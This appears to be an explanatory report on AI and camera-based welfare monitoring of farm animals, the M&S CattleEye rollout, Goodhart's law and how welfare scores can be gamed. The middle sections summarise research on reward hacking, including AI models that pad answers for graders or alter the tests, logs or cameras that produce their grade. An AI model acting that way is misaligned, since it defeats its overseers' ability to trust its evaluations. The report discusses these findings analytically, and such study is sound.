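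The monitoring produced 24,012 alerts, or about 16 a day on each farm. The farmers believed 55% of the alerts and doubted 8%, but they went to look at the cow after 21%, with one farm at 2% and another at 45%. They were more likely to check when there were 20 or fewer alerts in a day, during the working week, and when the cow had recently calved. As the year went on, they ignored more alerts completely.

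Ignoring an alert can be reasonable. *Using precision tools to manage and evaluate the effects of mineral and protein/energy supplements* describes a trial of 60 beef heifers in which 34 set off 146 health alerts. Only three of those 34 needed treatment, for symptoms of foot rot. Staff found nine more heifers that needed treatment for the same disease, none of which had set off an alert.

A system can find most of the sick animals and still raise many false alarms. GEA also makes milking robots, which issue alerts for mastitis, an infection of the udder. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis by Automatic Milking Systems in Bavarian Dairy Herds* covers 29 herds that used them. The best of GEA's alert lists included 41 of the 54 cows with clinical mastitis but also flagged about a fifth of the healthy cows, or roughly 325 animals. *Biosensors in precision livestock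 farming in dairy production* (2026) recommends ranking alerts by priority and telling farmers how many alerts to expect given how common disease is on real farms.

Workers may also lack the time to act on such information. *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming* (Baxter, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reports that stock-workers in pig trials said they could not do this and finish their regular tasks as well. Buying cameras to employ fewer people could make this worse.

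A better camera can help a farmer who overlooks mild limps, and fewer false alarms can help one who has too many cows to check. Neither does much to prevent deceit by someone who gains from reporting a low figure, because a person who hides lame cows already knows about them.

### Marks and Spencer's 46 dairy farms

In late August 2026 the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) announced that it was introducing AI monitoring from CattleEye on all 46 dairy farms that supply its own-brand milk (DairyReporter, *M&S backs AI-powered herd monitoring as part of dairy welfare drive*, 28 August 2026). M&S says it is the first retailer to do this across its entire milk supply.

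The system scores each cow's mobility and body condition (how fat or thin she is) and tracks both over time. It also monitors her lying time, feeding time and social interactions, which software combines with mobility into a "cow comfort score". M&S has not published the formula, so outsiders cannot tell how much extra lying time would offset a limp in the score.

M&S says the cameras are already in the farms' milking parlours. Cows do not lie down during milking, so the comfort score presumably also needs cameras in the housing. The system films cows only indoors, so it misses whatever happens at pasture.

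The farmers receive the data, and the comfort score also helps vets assess individual cows. Independent vets will continue to make regular welfare checks in person. FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026) reports that the cameras are meant to supplement those visits. The visits are an important safeguard because a vet can check the lameness scores against the cows.

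M&S says tests found that the algorithm performs as well as a trained welfare assessor, but it does not cite a study. Farmers Weekly's *M&S rolls out AI cattle monitoring across milk pool* attributes the information about testing to CattleEye. Work by Siachos and colleagues broadly supports the claim for lameness, although the camera and the vets both missed many cows with severe foot lesions. M&S offers no comparable evidence for the comfort score.

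During trials on some of the farms, farmers used the data on lying time to change the bedding for individual cows. Some adjusted feeding schedules so that cows stood less, and some altered stall design. A yearly inspection might never have prompted these sensible changes. M&S gives no figures for how much longer the cows lay down afterwards or whether fewer became lame.

FarmingUK notes that M&S has not disclosed how many cows the system will cover or whether farmers will have to pay for installation or a subscription. The announcement also leaves out who owns the data, whether M&S itself will see each farm's scores, and whether a poor score could affect a farmer's contract. These omissions make it hard to tell whether the system is a management tool for farmers or a way for M&S to check on them.

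M&S has published welfare results before. When its milk came from 37 farms, all certified by the RSPCA Assured scheme, it put each farm's assessment report on an interactive online map, according to FoodBev. It has made no similar commitment for the AI scores.

### The company behind the camera

M&S's announcement quotes CattleEye's chief executive, Terry Canning, but does not mention that GEA owns the company. GEA sells milking robots, herd-management software and food-processing equipment. When it bought CattleEye, it said it would add the technology to DairyNet, its herd-management product range, and that this could improve "herd health, farm productivity and financial stability".

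GEA's main customers in this business are dairy farmers, so it has a good reason to sell them a camera that finds lame cows. It would have less reason to publicise a welfare problem connected with milking robots. Tuyttens and colleagues describe Dutch herds that avoided part of their barn for no obvious reason. The cows stood for longer and spent less time lying, drinking and eating, which made lameness more likely. The affected farms were more likely than other farms to have milking robots and recently built barns.

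That association does not show that robots caused the problem, and Tuyttens and colleagues do not name a manufacturer. There is also no sign that GEA has influenced CattleEye's scores. But the M&S system measures lying time, and the company that supplies the measurements belongs to a group that sells equipment that might affect them.

### Scores for the milk buyer

A British assurance scheme considered going further than M&S by replacing its outside scorers with a 3D camera. For *Perceptions of farming stakeholders towards automating dairy cattle mobility and body condition*, Schillings, Bennett and Rose (2023) interviewed people involved in a trial meant to test whether the camera could do the job. Nine of the 11 farms belonged to the scheme, which required an independent person to score the cows every quarter.

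The 14 interviewees were the 11 farmers, two of the camera's developers and one person who worked for the scheme. Only two of the farmers had been able to use the camera by the second round of interviews in 2022, because of the pandemic and technical problems, so the study is mostly about what people expected. The farmers had also volunteered for a free trial, so they were probably more open to the idea than most farmers.

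Several farmers hoped the camera would make scoring fairer, since some people score more strictly than others. One called the scores that farmers themselves report to supermarkets "a work of fiction" and said farmers are "not liars, but they're pushed towards not telling the truth". One farmer's opinion doesn't show how common false reporting is, but it describes farmers reporting scores they know are wrong, which is a different problem from bias.

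Another farmer found the camera's early scores very harsh, with half the herd classed as lame. The farmer thought people might use the camera for management but would never use it for a milk contract, because it would make them "look terrible". The camera may well have been wrong, but farmers typically miss two thirds or more of their lame cows, so an accurate camera would also look harsh to many of them. A vendor that depends on farmers for sales has a commercial reason to avoid harsh scores.

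Farmers also worried about being penalised for using a different method from their neighbours. Suppose two farms each have 24 lame cows in a herd of 100. One uses an accurate camera and reports 24, while the other counts by eye and reports seven. A buyer who accepts both figures will think the farm with the camera has worse welfare. Making the camera compulsory would solve this, and one farmer favoured it for that reason. Another pointed out that a £6,000 camera costs £6 per cow in a herd of 1,000 and £60 per cow in a herd of 100.

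Opinions differed most over who should hold the data. During the trial the farmers passed the camera's results to the scheme themselves. One said there was nothing to hide, and another was happy to give the scheme direct access because it would mean one less task. A third imagined a faulty camera reporting 400 severely lame cows and bringing the police to the door. One developer feared that farmers would see the camera as "Big Brother" if the scheme or the milk buyer could check the results at any time.

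In a survey of 1,000 Australian farmers cited by Schillings and colleagues, only 9% said they understood the terms on data ownership well, and more than half had little trust in technology providers to keep their data private. Li found that start-ups respond by promising farmers that nobody, including the start-up, can see the data without permission. This protects farmers from misuse of their records, but it makes it harder for auditors, governments and the public to find out how the animals are doing. Even if every score is accurate, a farmer who chooses what to share can withhold the records from a bad month.

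### Does monitoring entrench intensive farming?

Some critics think even accurate, honest monitoring could eventually harm animals by making intensive farms easier to run. Stevenson bases this argument on what he calls welfare potential. A spacious indoor farm or an outdoor one can provide good welfare with good design and management, but a crowded, barren one cannot, however skilled its staff. If PLF mainly helps crowded, barren farms survive, it reduces some of the suffering there but also prolongs the conditions that cause the rest.

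Stevenson accepts that early warnings help, and he would welcome a system that detected lameness in cows at pasture. He worries that farmers will treat symptoms instead of removing causes. For example, software may detect the first signs of tail biting among pigs. The biggest risk factor is a pen with nothing for the pigs to root in or chew, and a farmer who can contain each outbreak has less reason to change the pen.

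Sentient Media's *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* (2026) quotes similar objections to software that detects pain. Leonie Bossert, an ethicist at the University of Vienna, and her co-author argue that people already know the main causes of pain on farms, including poor housing and painful routine procedures, and should spend resources on preventing them. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, adds that producers could use the technology to market factory farming as kind to animals.

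Tucker-Davis (2025) makes the broadest case against PLF in *Why Promoting Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) is a Strategic Mistake for Animal Advocates*. He argues that by lowering mortality, labour costs and feed use, PLF will make factory farms more competitive and therefore harder to replace with other ways of producing food. He compares it to antibiotics, which let farmers keep animals closer together by controlling disease. He also expects large companies to drive out small farms that cannot afford the equipment, and regulators to come to depend on data the industry produces.

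The farmer's figures of £6 or £60 per cow support the point about small farms. Tucker-Davis's overall conclusion that PLF will do more harm than good is less well supported, because he does not estimate how many more animals farms would keep or for how much longer. The conclusion also depends on what would happen without PLF. If intensive farming would continue at much the same scale without it, the animals would lose the benefits of monitoring and gain nothing.

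*Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World* presents the case for PLF. Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues (2020) point out that lameness, tail biting and other serious problems have persisted despite laws, codes of practice and daily inspections by farmers, and they conclude that the present way of observing animals is inadequate. PLF could follow each animal through its whole life, including transport and slaughter, produce records comparable between farms, and watch animals without a person nearby to disturb them.

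Buller and colleagues concede to critics that the technology has so far focused on health and productivity, that this focus should not come to define welfare, and that developers have paid less attention to farms with higher welfare standards. In response, they propose involving scientists, animal welfare groups and policymakers in designing the systems.

Animal advocates disagree about whether to take part in developing PLF. In a reply to Tucker-Davis, a commenter named ThomNorman argued that PLF will probably spread regardless of what advocates do, and that some of them should work with developers while others campaign against it. Tucker-Davis agreed that ignoring PLF would be a mistake, but he wanted advocates to press governments for restrictions. His post suggests banning fully automated farms with no staff on site and requiring public access to welfare data.

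The two sides partly make different comparisons. Buller and colleagues compare a monitored farm with the same farm under occasional human observation. On that comparison, the case for monitoring is strong, provided that somebody acts on the results. Stevenson and Tucker-Davis compare the monitored farm with a different kind of farming or with no farming at all. Data on whether farms increase their herds or stocking densities after installing PLF could help settle their claim, but neither side presents any.

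Monitoring could even produce evidence against intensive systems. Stevenson notes that EFSA has concluded that dairy cows kept indoors all year have a higher risk of lameness and mastitis. If housed and grazing herds were scored accurately on a common scale, the scores could show the public how large the difference in lameness is. But people outside the supply chain would need access to the scores, and the farms with the worst results would have the most reason to refuse access.

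## Why does a good measure fail once a system is rewarded for it?

A study that compares a lameness camera with a vet shows how well the camera's score tracks lameness on farms as they currently run. If a milk buyer starts paying for good scores, farms have a reason to run differently, and the study's findings may no longer hold. Goodhart argued in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities try to use it for control.

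People have since applied Goodhart's name to several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. None of its examples comes from farming, so the farm cases here illustrate the mechanisms but are not evidence of how often each occurs.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional failure affects every inexact measure, even when everyone is honest and no one changes their behaviour. A farm's score is its true welfare plus some error, so a buyer who picks the farms with the highest scores picks partly for good welfare and partly for lucky errors. If the errors vary as much from farm to farm as welfare does, and are unrelated to it, a farm that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. The buyer still gets better farms than a random choice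 would give, but they are not as good as their scores suggest.

Extremal failure happens when pressure drives a measure outside the range in which people checked it. A dairy cow that falls ill usually gives less milk, so a drop in yield is a useful warning within an ordinary herd. But after generations of breeding for yield, more milk is no longer a sign of a healthier animal. Instruments can fail in the same way, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed the gauge was built for.

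In causal failure, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. Suppose a manager notices that healthy flocks move more on camera, and turns up the lights. The birds move more, their health stays the same, and the activity score now partly measures the lighting. The manager may sincerely believe the brighter light helps the birds.

Adversarial failure involves a second party with aims of its own. A milk buyer who wants fewer lame cows might pay farms for each case of lameness they treat, and some farms would then record treatments for cows that aren't lame. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which British officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

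The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be much use, and that it depends on who is acting, while the regressional and extremal categories depend on statistics. The categories do overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that an adversary can work through any of the other mechanisms. It is often more useful for an inspector or a buyer to ask what the farm did to raise its score.

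### Helping, gaming and tampering

A farm can raise a score by helping the animals, by changing only the sign that the system scores (proxy gaming), or by interfering with the measurement (measurement tampering). Suppose a dairy farm's system scores how evenly cows walk, using a camera above the passage out of the milking parlour. The farm could trim its cows' feet and replace rough flooring, so that fewer cows are in pain. It could lay rubber matting only in the filmed passage, so that cows with sore feet walk more evenly while they are filmed. Or it could tilt the camera or send the worst cows out through another door.

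Gaming and tampering call for different checks. A vet who scored the whole herd independently would find the lame cows that were missing from the camera's record. But a vet who watched the cows in the matted passage would also see them walk evenly, and would confirm the camera's score. Somebody would have to watch the cows on concrete or check their feet for lesions to discover the effect of the matting.

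Some actions are hard to classify. A painkiller relieves a lame cow's pain and makes her walk more evenly, but it may leave the cause untreated.

Computer scientists call it "reward hacking" when a program raises its score in ways its designers did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of it. They consider the line between gaming and tampering imprecise, because a scoring rule could penalise tampering if the system recorded its effects. For example, a buyer could deduct points for moving a camera if the camera logged its own angle.

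Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort the tricks of AI models into four levels. At the lowest, a model pads its answers with features that graders tend to like. At the highest, it alters the tests, logs or cameras that produce the grade. They expect models to move up these levels as they become more capable. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, similarly conjecture that beyond some threshold of capability a program stops gaming its evaluation and starts to degrade it, though they analyse this only partially. The order need not hold for people, because unplugging a sensor takes less ingenuity than discovering that matting in one passage improves a gait score.

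### A farm with three choices

Suppose a broiler farm can spend money on extra space (*x* units), on litter care that keeps the floor dry (*y* units), and on a cosmetic action that improves the birds' score without doing anything for them (*z* units). The numbers are invented:

*welfare = 4x + 2y*

*score = 2y + 3z*

A unit of space costs 3, and a unit of litter care or cosmetic action costs 1. A buyer pays the farm 1 for each point of the score. The staff have time for at most 10 units of litter care and cosmetic action combined. Welfare is 0 when the farm does nothing beyond its normal practice.

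Each unit of litter care earns 2 and costs 1, so it adds 1 to profit. Each unit of cosmetic action earns 3 and costs 1, so it adds 2. Space earns nothing and costs 3. The most profitable plan is to spend all staff time on cosmetic action, which gives a score of 30 and a welfare of 0.

A validation study done before the buyer offered a bonus would not have revealed the problem. No farm had a reason to take the cosmetic action then, so *z* was 0 everywhere. Among farms with the same amount of space, the score and the birds' welfare would have risen and fallen together exactly. The bonus made the cosmetic action worthwhile, although the formula for the score stayed the same.

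Now suppose that inspectors sometimes catch the cosmetic action, and the expected penalty is 3 per unit (for example, a 1 in 10 chance of a fine of 30). Each unit of cosmetic action now loses the farm 1, so the farm puts all 10 units of staff time into litter care. Welfare rises from 0 to 20, but the score falls from 30 to 20, so a buyer who saw only the scores would think the birds were doing worse.

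Because the two jobs compete for the same staff time, any expected penalty above 1 makes litter care the better choice, so the penalty did not have to be as high as 3.

No penalty on cosmetic action gives the farm a reason to provide space, which costs money and earns no points. Space stays at 0 until a rule requires it. A welfare floor of 5 units adds 20 to welfare, whatever the farm does about the score:

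| Rules | Space | Litter care | Cosmetic action | Score | Welfare | Profit from these choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Bonus and penalty | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Bonus and floor | 5 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Bonus, penalty and floor | 5 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 40 | −5 |

With all three rules in place, the birds do best and the farm loses 5. The farm would have to cover that loss from chicken sales, or the buyer would have to pay more. If farms cannot afford the floor, they have a reason to evade it or leave the business.

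The buyer could instead add space to the score. That would work if each unit of space earned more than 3 points, and space is fairly easy to measure. Neither a score nor a minimum would work for something nobody can measure, such as how content the birds are.

### What the formal results prove

Skalse and colleagues studied when a proxy is completely safe to optimise in programs that learn from a reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true goal. A proxy is hackable if one plan scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. The broiler farm's score is hackable because ten units of cosmetic action produce a higher score but lower welfare than ten units of litter care.

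The paper's simplest example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is incomplete but unhackable. It never ranks a worse plan above a better one, because the missing room is never worth more than a room that counts. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

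That example depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Suppose it could clean a room on some days and skip it on others. If it cleaned only the attic, nine days out of ten, it would earn more reward than if it cleaned only the kitchen every day, but the owner would get less cleaning. The reward that counts two rooms is therefore hackable as well.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When a program can vary its behaviour by small degrees, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all plans exactly as the true goal does or gives them all the same score. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Farms can vary litter care and ventilation by small degrees, so an imperfect welfare score will nearly always be hackable in this sense.

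This is a strict standard, because a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if it is small and unlikely to be found. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if a program can choose only from a finite list of plans, but they do not claim that a designer will pick such a proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this proof needs an extra condition to exclude a degenerate case, and describes the omission as a minor oversight.

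The same paper extends the problem to simulators. A controller that plans inside a simulated barn can choose badly even if its reward formula is perfect, because the simulation may rank two plans in the wrong order. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable when there are many possible plans, and a short list of plans does not guarantee that they can be avoided, as it does for rewards. The paper proposes limiting how far ahead the controller plans, so that simulation errors have less time to build up. This matters for designs such as Amiri's simulated cattle barn.

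*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) draws on a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true goal under some existing practice is hackable only if optimising it fully gives a worse result than that practice did. For a farm, the natural comparison is its practice before the bonus. If the broiler farm used to spend 4 units on litter care, its welfare was 8, and the fall to 0 counts as hacking. If it used to do nothing extra, the result doesn't count as hacking because its birds have lost nothing, even though the buyer has paid 30 for no benefit. To apply this definition, somebody has to measure welfare before the bonus starts, and not only by the score.

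### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with limited resources and several features that people value, where a program is rewarded for only some of those features. They first show that if the program settles on a final plan, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. If a plan left one of them above its minimum, the program could raise its reward by shifting a little of that feature's resources to a rewarded one, so it would not settle on that plan. Space on the broiler farm goes to 0 for much the same reason, except that the farm saves money by cutting it.

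Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any incomplete reward eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or bad, which is typical when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the one before. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to do great harm. A welfare floor removes the second condition for the feature it covers. The farm will still provide only the minimum, so the level of the floor matters a great deal.

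They also study two remedies. The first is to have the program leave every omitted feature unchanged while it pursues its reward. If it can do this, a gain in reward is a real gain. The second is for people to revise the reward often, so that it always includes the features that matter most at the time. Revision works only if the program changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and if it gives up an omitted feature only when that gains something the reward counts. Without the second condition, switching the program off immediately gives the best guaranteed result.

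The model also assumes that the person revising the reward can see every feature, including those the reward leaves out. On a farm with sensors only for the scored features, nobody has that information. A buyer who wanted to revise a bonus after each flock would need someone to inspect the shed for whatever the score had missed.

Wang and Huang reach a related conclusion with a model adapted from economic theory about workers who have several tasks. The program has limited effort and responds partly to its evaluation and partly to the true goal. They prove that it puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out, and that the shortfall depends on how much weight it gives the true goal. Suppose the farmer on the broiler farm personally cares about the birds. If a point of welfare is worth more than 0.5 to the farmer, litter care beats cosmetic action even without a penalty, and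 if it is worth more than 0.75, the farmer will also pay for space.

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as a system controls more equipment, because devices interact. For example, faster fans dry the litter but can chill young birds if the heating is set low. Five devices form 10 pairs and ten form 45, so the share of effects that anyone checks shrinks towards zero unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the number of pairs. This assumes that a fixed share of pairs interact in ways that matter. Wang and Huang draw on systems engineering to justify this assumption, but it may not hold in a barn, where most devices do simple jobs.

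All these models represent the true goal as a single number or ranking. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes that recent research disputes whether any reward function can fully describe human preferences. The same doubt applies to animal welfare. The formula for the broiler farm assumes that a unit of space is worth twice as much to the birds as a unit of litter care, and welfare scientists could reasonably disagree.

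### Stopping before the measure breaks

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for cases in which pursuing a proxy first helps the true goal and then harms it. They trained programs on simple simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so Goodhart's law was common in these simulations but far from universal.

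The broiler farm shows how the pattern can arise. Suppose the farm starts with free staff time and expands its two jobs gradually, in proportion to the profit from each, adding two units of cosmetic action for every unit of litter care. At first the score and the birds' welfare rise together. When the 10 units of time run out, welfare is a little under 7. After that, the farm can raise its profit only by moving staff from litter care to cosmetic action, and welfare falls back to 0.

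Karwowski and colleagues give the same explanation for their results, using geometry. The program moves in the direction that improves the proxy fastest, which partly matches the direction that improves the true goal. When it reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to turn and follow that limit, which may lead it away from the true goal. The risk grows with further optimisation because the program meets more limits and gains less after each one.

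They use this to work out when to stop, by tracking how much the proxy improves for a given change in behaviour. On the farm, adding one unit of litter care and two of cosmetic action raises profit by 5, while moving one unit of time from one job to the other raises it by only 1. Given an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from the true goal, the program stops once the gain is too small to rule out harm. This prevented the fall in every experiment, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of the task. The guarantee no longer holds if the proxy differs from the true goal by more than the assumed limit.

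A rule for when to stop optimising therefore requires an estimate of how wrong the proxy can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance how far a general-purpose AI system can be optimised before the proxy fails, because nobody can write down exactly what people want from the system. It concludes that developers need a firm limit on how far they optimise such systems. The problem is easier on a farm, because a vet can examine a sample of animals as scores rise to check whether welfare is still improving.

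### How large the errors can get

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of optimising a measure depends heavily on its largest errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones are uncommon but do occur, and light-tailed if they are so rare that they hardly matter. Ordinary disagreement between two assessors is probably light-tailed. A trick that earns a farm full marks whatever the state of its animals would produce a heavy tail, because the few farms that discovered it would have very large errors in their scores.

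As a buyer demands higher scores, the farms that used such a trick make up a growing share of those that qualify. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if further pressure on the measure does nothing for the goal, and strong if it harms the goal.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a more hopeful case. If welfare and the errors both follow bell curves, and welfare varies more than the errors do, average welfare keeps rising as the buyer raises the minimum score. Suppose the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance of welfare, and the two are unrelated. Welfare on farms selected for very high scores would then exceed the average by about four fifths as much as their scores suggest. The score would be a poor guide to which farm in that top group is best, but selecting by it would still have raised average welfare.

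Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the measure's errors are heavy-tailed and the largest errors occur where the value of the goal is lowest. In that case, selecting harder for high scores moves the average value of the goal closer to its minimum. Farms could plausibly show the same pattern, because those with the worst welfare have the most to gain from gaming the measure. Inspectors therefore have reason to visit the highest-scoring farms as well as the lowest, and to use a different measure when they do.

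### When a proxy survives

A proxy is more likely to keep working if the pressure on it is weak. A farmer who uses lameness scores only to choose which cows to trim gains nothing from a false score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result it calls Goldilocks' Law. Under certain conditions, a program with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on the present situation by pursuing even a proxy that carries little information about the true goal. A sufficiently capable program pursuing the same proxy causes a catastrophe.

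Weak pressure helps only if the easiest ways to raise the score are good for the animals. On the broiler farm they are not, so a smaller bonus would not solve the problem. If the buyer paid between a third and a half of a unit per point, cosmetic action would be profitable but litter care would not. Capping the total bonus at 20 would not help either, because the farm could reach the cap with fewer than 7 units of cosmetic action and no litter care.

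A measure is also less likely to fail when the system has few ways to raise it without improving welfare. The ventilation controller in the broiler house at Namwon only picks one of six fan stages. It cannot brighten the lights, move a camera or edit a record, so if a buyer scored the flock's activity, the controller would have few ways to raise the score except by changing the air around the birds. The manager could do all of those things, so a score that is a safe target for a simple controller may be an unsafe basis for the manager's bonus.

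A buyer can make cosmetic actions less useful by combining several measures. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains programs against a set of plausible proxies instead of one. If the buyer of the broilers also had a moisture probe in the litter, which gave a second score of 2*y*, and paid for whichever score was lower, cosmetic action would earn nothing. The farm would then choose 10 units of litter care without any penalty. But adding measures does not help with a feature that all of them omit. Neither score includes space, so the farm would still provide none.

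The most serious threat to a welfare score is therefore an omitted feature that costs the farm money to provide. Some omissions are harmless because the farm has its own reasons to provide the feature. For example, a lameness score doesn't measure whether cows have enough to drink, but thirsty cows give less milk. Dairy cows will also push through a heavy gate to reach a rotating brush, but brushes cost money, and a bonus for sound feet and good body condition gives the farm no reason to install one. If brushes matter to cows as much as this behaviour suggests, the score has to include them or a rule has to require them.

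## Can a welfare score rise while the animals are no better off?

The broiler farm's score was hypothetical, but real welfare scores can be analyzed the same way. The Welfare Quality protocol has a published formula. Researchers have used it to calculate how much each change on a dairy farm would raise the farm's rating, and some of the cheapest changes raise it the most.

Most of these calculations are sensitivity tests, in which a researcher changes one of the figures an assessor recorded on a real farm and recalculates the rating. The tests show which changes would raise the rating, but they are not evidence that any farmer has cheated.

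### From 63 measures to one class

Welfare Quality's *Assessment protocol for cattle* (2009) contains the measures and the formula that combines them into a single class in three steps. Most papers list about 30 measures. *Evaluating results of the welfare quality multi-criteria evaluation model* (De Vries, Bokkers and colleagues, 2013) lists 63 because it counts parts of some measures separately, such as the words "relaxed" and "happy" that assessors use to rate a herd's mood.

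The first step produces scores from 0 to 100 for 12 criteria, such as absence of prolonged thirst and absence of injuries. For thirst, the assessor answers yes-or-no questions about the drinkers, and each combination of answers has a fixed score. For disease, each disorder has a warning level and an alarm level, and the score depends on how many of these levels the herd exceeds. The thermal comfort criterion has no measure for cattle, so the formula uses the better of the other two housing scores.

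The second step combines the 12 criteria into four principles: feeding, housing, health and behaviour. The designers did not want a good score to cancel out a bad one, so the formula gives more weight to whichever criterion scores worse. Feeding has only two criteria, absence of hunger, which depends on the share of very lean cows, and absence of thirst:

*if thirst has the lower score: feeding = 0.12 × hunger score + 0.88 × thirst score*

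*if hunger has the lower score: feeding = 0.73 × hunger score + 0.27 × thirst score*

Suppose a herd scores 100 on one of two criteria, hunger and thirst, and 20 on the other. A simple average would be 60, but the formula gives about 42 if the low score is for hunger and about 30 if it is for thirst. The designers chose the weights by asking panels of scientists to rank and score farms, some of them imaginary, and then fitting the formula to their answers.

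In the third step, the four principle scores determine the class:

| Class | Every principle must be above | In addition |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 55 | Two principles above 80 |
| Enhanced | 20 | Two principles above 55 |
| Acceptable | 10 | Three principles above 20 |

A herd that falls short of "acceptable" is "not classified", which de Vries and colleagues call "unacceptable". Some later papers set each threshold five points lower.

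### Seven clean bowls or twelve with one dirty

*A New, Practical Animal Welfare Assessment for Dairy Farmers* (Van Eerdenburg, Di Giacinto and colleagues, 2021) compares two farms with 100 cows each. The first has seven clean water bowls, fewer than the protocol recommends, and scores 60 for thirst. The second has twelve bowls, more than enough, but one is dirty. The assessor therefore has to answer "no" when asked whether the drinkers are clean, which limits the farm's score to 32.

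If neither farm has any very lean cows, both score 100 for hunger. Their feeding scores are:

*seven clean bowls: 0.12 × 100 + 0.88 × 60 = 64.8*

*twelve bowls, one dirty: 0.12 × 100 + 0.88 × 32 = 40.2*

Only the first farm is above the 55 that counts towards the "enhanced" class, although the second has eleven clean bowls to its seven.

This difference can determine a herd's welfare class. Barry, Ellingsen-Dalskau and colleagues (2023), in *Obtaining an animal welfare status in Norwegian dairy herds*, assessed 155 herds, whose average scores were 63 for housing, 38 for health and 48 for behaviour. A herd with those three scores would be classed as "enhanced" with the seven clean bowls but only "acceptable" with the twelve.

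The second farmer could clean the dirty bowl, which would help the cows a little. Taking it off the wall would raise the thirst score by just as much, from 32 to 100, because eleven clean bowls are still enough for 100 cows. But the cows would have one fewer place to drink.

A welfare score can also change by chance. Van Eerdenburg and colleagues point out that no farmer can clean every drinker several times a day, so an assessor will often find a dirty one. A herd's class may then depend on whether a cow fouled a drinker that morning.

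### Changing one figure at a time

De Vries and colleagues tested the formula on 196 Dutch dairy herds. They had enough valid data to classify 179 of them: 16 were unacceptable, 85 acceptable, 78 enhanced and none excellent. They then improved one measure at a time to the value typical of the next class up, and counted how many herds would move. For the 16 unacceptable herds, the results were:

| Change to a single measure | Herds that moved up |
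|---|---|
| Enough drinkers | 13 |
| Very lean cows reduced to 3.3% | 11 |
| Severely lame cows reduced to 5.3% | 1 |

Four of the 13 herds with improved drinkers skipped a class to reach "enhanced". Among the 85 herds rated "acceptable", reducing the share of cows that bumped into the stall as they lay down was the most effective change, and it moved 21 herds to a higher class. Adding drinkers moved nine, and reducing the share of cows whose milk showed signs of udder infection moved none.

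The comparison is somewhat uneven because the change in lameness was smaller than the change in drinkers. A herd either had enough drinkers or did not, so fixing them moved it from the worst value to the best, while severe lameness fell only from a typical 9.3% to 5.3%. De Graaf, Ampe and colleagues tested much larger changes on 491 herds from ten countries in *Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality® scores to changing values* (2018). Even when they set severe lameness to 100% in the data, only 10% of herds dropped a class. In theory, a herd in which every cow is severely lame could still be classed as "acceptable".

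Data from real herds support the same conclusion. In the Dutch sample, up to 47% of cows were severely lame in a herd rated acceptable, and up to 25% in one rated enhanced. De Vries and colleagues chose about half their herds from the worst 5% on a health index based on deaths, udder infections and unsteady milk production, yet these herds were no more likely than the others to receive a low rating.

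In *Navigating the iceberg*, Heath, Browne and colleagues (2014) fully assessed 92 farms in England and Wales to find out whether a shorter assessment could predict the final class. The thirst criterion alone gave the right class 88% of the time. According to van Eerdenburg and colleagues, 57 of the farms were enhanced and 35 acceptable, so guessing "enhanced" every time would have been right for 62%. Looking only at the drinkers therefore produced about two thirds fewer errors than guessing.

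Heath and colleagues concluded that the result was an unintended consequence of how the formula combines measures, and that it damaged the rating's credibility. They did not recommend replacing the protocol with a water inspection, although an assessor could check the drinkers in 15 minutes.

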